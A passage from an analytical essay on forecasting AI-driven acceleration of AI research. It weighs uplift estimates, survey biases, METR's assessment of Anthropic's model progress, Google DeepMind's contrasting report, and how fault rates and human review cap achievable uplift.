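Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the Automated Coder's uplift at 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. With a start date of August 2026, these estimates put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

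Kokotajlo chose 2 after weighing estimates that disagree widely. The table shows the date that each would give if nothing else changed.

| Present uplift | Where the value comes from | Months to wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | New developers in METR's follow-up trial | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | Returning developers in the same trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | 24 | August 2028 |
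| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in spring 2026 | 13 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR thought its trial had missed the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. He expects the uplift for coding alone to be higher than Greenblatt's figure of 1.7, which also covers work that AI speeds up less.

The trial results were also old by August 2026. If they describe developers in about November 2025, and the gain doubled every five months after that, an uplift of 1.2 would have grown to 1.7 by August, and an uplift of 1.04 to 1.14. The waits would then be 24 and 35 months, respectively. Much of the remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference in uplift, since Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than the open-source developers in the trial.

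Faults in AI-assisted code delay the forecast date more when uplift is small, because the same repair time removes a larger share of the gain (uplift minus one). Each halving of the gain adds one doubling time to the wait. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 50 with it, but the AI version later needs an average of 10 extra minutes of repairs. The uplift is then 1.67 instead of 2, and the forecast date for the Automated Coder is about three months later. If the task had taken 80 minutes with AI, the same repairs would cut the uplift from 1.25 to 1.11 and delay the date by almost six months.

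An error in the Automated Coder's level matters less. The level is 32 in the median case of the AI Futures Project's full model. Kokotajlo used 20 because that model doesn't account for people using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than humans would. Using 32 instead of 20 lengthens the wait from 21 months to 25.

A reader commented on the post that speeding up programmers, however large the speedup, doesn't show that AI can work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of the work instantly and only people can do the rest. The uplift is 20, but a company that laid off its programmers would finish nothing. The full model avoids this problem by setting the milestone at the point where AI can do every kind of coding task. The simple model has to assume that an uplift of 20 will come at about the time AI reaches that point.

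Kokotajlo's overall forecast, which combined several methods, had a median of November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The three methods for dating the Automated Coder, based on uplift, time horizon and company revenue, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the authors chose most of the inputs by judgement. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift values.

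### Does a steady bias leave the trend intact?

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the second figure was for Mythos Preview, which was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. The estimate therefore uses the date when a model that good would have arrived on the long-term trend, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

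The paper concedes that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown. Whether this is right depends on the kind of bias. The table uses the seven-month interval without the correction for Mythos Preview, and starts the forecast from the true second value.

| How staff overestimate | True uplift, first survey | True uplift, second survey | Doubling time | Wait after the second survey |
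|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 1.25 | 4 | 2.0 months | 5 months |
| They double the gain, U − 1 | 1.125 | 2.5 | 2.0 months | 7 months |
| They inflate U by 20% | 1.04 | 3.33 | 1.2 months | 4 months |
| They are right at first, then double U | 1.25 | 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |

The authors' argument holds in the second row, where the bias multiplies the gain by a constant. In the third row, staff exaggerate their total speed by a constant 20%. This accounts for most of the small gain reported in the first survey but little of the large gain reported in the second, so the true growth is faster than the reports suggest. Correcting for the exaggeration therefore lowers today's uplift but makes the forecast date earlier. With a larger exaggeration, the calculation fails. METR's early-2025 developers overestimated their speed about 1.5-fold. If Anthropic's staff did the same in the first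 survey, their true uplift was 0.83, meaning AI was slowing them down. The gain would then be negative, and it isn't possible to calculate a doubling time from a negative gain.

The last row is the most worrying for the forecast, because there is good reason to expect the bias to grow. As agents improve, people take on more work they would never have done by hand, which inflates their estimates of the time saved.

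The two surveys also used different samples. According to the authors' notes, 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while 4 was the geometric mean from the later survey. If heavy users gain more than their colleagues, typical uplift was below 1.25 in the first survey and has grown faster than the figures suggest. That error would partly offset a growing bias, but measuring the offset would require asking the same people the same question twice.

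Other estimates give slower growth. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, put the speed-up for research engineers at 1.4 at the start of the year and about 1.6 by the time of writing. If that took three months, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling about every five months, which matches Kokotajlo's figure. But both numbers are rounded. If the first was between 1.35 and 1.45 and the second between 1.55 and 1.65, the doubling time could be anywhere from 3 to 10 months.

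In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported effect of AI on the value of their work rose from 1.3 times to 2 times in a year, so the gain above 1 doubled in about seven months. The survey measured the value of work rather than coding uplift, and respondents had to recall the first figure. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of five lengthens the simple model's wait from 21 months to 30, while using 3.5 months shortens it to 15. The doubling time matters about as much as the present uplift, but the evidence for it is weaker because it depends on the difference between two poor measurements.

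### Measuring models instead of code

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, largely avoids these problems by estimating how quickly the company's models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

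METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public. METR also never tried the unreleased models itself, and according to Brinsa, it didn't ask to.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

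The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or statistical assumptions. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

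A single strong model can also make progress appear to have sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration in its index at that time ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times. It also estimates from the graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than a model released two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months.

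If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, progress should have returned to its old rate afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone leave this possible, but that scores from the unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the data quite well. This is an informal fit to a handful of models, but it shows how a jump can account for only part of the 1.9 figure.

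### Errors avoided and errors added

Benchmark scores don't depend on how many lines of code Claude writes, whether anyone labelled them or how productive its users feel. If a fault ruins an experiment, the wasted work slows progress on the next model, so the scores reflect the delay even if nobody finds the fault. Kwa's estimate from merged code requires guesses about all of these things.

But benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that a program can check, and METR's own study of SWE-bench found that roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. If models improve faster at passing tests than at producing work that people can use, the index exaggerates the acceleration. Test questions that get into the training data by mistake can also raise a model's scores and make it look better than it is.

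It's also unclear whether a point on the index represents the same improvement in 2026 as in 2024. A doubling of speed on one scale could be a smaller increase on another, which probably explains part of the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

Some news reports omitted the qualification about well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR did not measure how quickly the company develops products or how well its models handle open-ended work.

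### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Counts of code at least show that someone used AI, whereas a rise in benchmark scores could have many causes. METR guessed that AI's share was 80% but called the figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

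Interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Brinsa also explains that the estimate of a twelvefold personal uplift is the average of informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the estimate as very loose evidence.

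Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would settle the question, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Readers can therefore check the 1.9 figure against a published graph, but they can't verify the 80% figure.

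Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, may instead explain Anthropic's acceleration. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Few people credited coding agents for that acceleration, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly supports this account, as it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

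This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with the claim that AI causes most of the acceleration now, but the reasons for that claim are redacted. Future scores could help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's progress sped up and then continued at a roughly constant new rate. If AI is the main cause at Anthropic, and each model helps more than the last, progress there should keep getting faster.

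### The November revision

Within days of METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues derived their R&D acceleration of 1.7 from its two judgements. Two simple calculations give about the same answer. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, an overall rate of 1.9 means an R&D acceleration of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. If AI caused 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the acceleration is 2^0.8 = 1.74.

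The first calculation also shows how far errors in METR's two numbers could move the result:

| Rate of progress relative to earlier | R&D acceleration if AI caused half of the extra speed | R&D acceleration if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.63 (dprkay's fit after the jump) | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| 1.9 (METR's main analysis) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (the highest of METR's alternatives) | 1.95 | 2.52 |

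An acceleration of 1.7 was well above what the project's model had predicted. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. It was also about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the project well known. In August, the authors had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of that scenario's pace.

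Kokotajlo and his co-authors shortened their forecasts sharply. The forecasts now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. It is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's assessment as the biggest single influence.

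| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
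| Keep only the full model's simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and depends most on the 1.7 figure. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because the remaining simulations had less rapid growth. Selecting simulations this way treats 1.7 as known. When a measurement is uncertain, a very surprising result should shift a forecast less than this selection does.

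Suppose the acceleration could only be 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.25, with a probability of 96%. If METR's evidence would be five times as likely under 1.7 as under 1.25, the probability of 1.7 rises to 0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) = 17%. It reaches 50% only if the evidence is 24 times as likely. The authors had other reasons to shorten their forecasts. They also think the model that produced the 4% was poor, and they explore why in the post. But a reader who trusted the August model has less reason to accept the February date.

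The agreement between the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was unusually fast for some temporary reason, several of the forecast dates will be too early.

A mistake about what caused recent progress would affect some of these forecasts less than others. The research-taste method extends the recent rate of progress, so it gives the same date whether that rate comes from AI, new hires or a better training method. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, taking the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Shortages of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

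Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the earlier dates an improvement but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and thinks they should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

The uncertainty matters more immediately for Anthropic, whose warning threshold is a doubling of the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The threshold applies only if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic told investors that it might do so imminently. The published benchmark data can't show which of them is right, because they give an estimate of 1.9, with alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9.

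### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to an October report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

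This is a useful counterexample to forecasts that start from AI's share of code, but it is weaker evidence that AI isn't helping at all. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work, so a company could need growing help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. Google DeepMind's index and Anthropic's may also weight different benchmarks. A company can also see little acceleration because its staff have weaker agents or too little computing power for their experiments.

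Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later sounded more positive. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in two months, or he may have meant something broader than the October report did. His comment can't replace the October measurement, because "a major factor" could describe an R&D acceleration of 1.1 or 2. But it does make the October report a poor basis for assuming that Google DeepMind will see no acceleration in 2027.

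### What defect data could still change

Forecasters still need to count defects, even if benchmark scores already reflect the effects of past faults. They need to know whether progress will continue as AI does more of the work, and that depends on how much of that work people still have to check.

An uplift of 20 leaves very little time for checking. A task that took 100 minutes by hand must take no more than 5 minutes of a person's time, including instructions, review and any later repairs. If review alone takes 10 minutes, the uplift can't exceed 10, however quickly AI writes the code. Extrapolating from an uplift of 2 wouldn't reveal this limit, because review would take only 10 of the 50 minutes a person spends on the task.

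Whether people can skip the review depends on the fault rate. Suppose each faulty task costs 200 minutes to diagnose and repair, and a 10-minute review catches half of the faults before they cause any cost. Ignoring the time needed for instructions:

| Share of AI tasks with a fault | Human time with review | Human time without review | Best uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
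| 5% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 |
| 2% | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 |

Under these assumptions, a company can reach an uplift of 20 only if it stops reviewing the work and no more than 2.5% of tasks have a fault. Cutting the fault rate from 10% to 2% raises the highest achievable uplift fivefold, even if AI writes code no faster. Spending less human effort on review would also help, for example by having a second agent do most of it. A study that finds the same revert rate for AI and human code doesn't establish the fault rate without review, because people reviewed much of that code before it merged. To measure that rate, a company would need to track faults in changes merged without human review.

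AI is already strongest on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's set of tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that the horizon is only a third to half as long as on METR's set. These estimates imply that AI can handle tasks 40 to 60 times as long when they are easy to check as when they are chosen at random from company work. Benchmarks require easily checked tasks, so their scores may rise well before companies can leave AI's ordinary work unchecked.

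In the August post, Halstead raises the related worry that growth in uplift could slow just when the simple model predicts uplift will reach 20. AI's unreliable judgement and imperfect alignment have already held uplift down, so the past trend includes their effect. But if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, they could become the main limit on uplift.

The harm an undetected fault does also depends on the task. A wrong graph may do little harm, but an agent that builds on its own earlier experiments could repeat an undetected fault many times before a person checked its work. Average defect density doesn't distinguish these cases. To forecast when people can stop checking, researchers need separate fault rates and estimates of repair effort for the kinds of work where a mistake would do serious harm.
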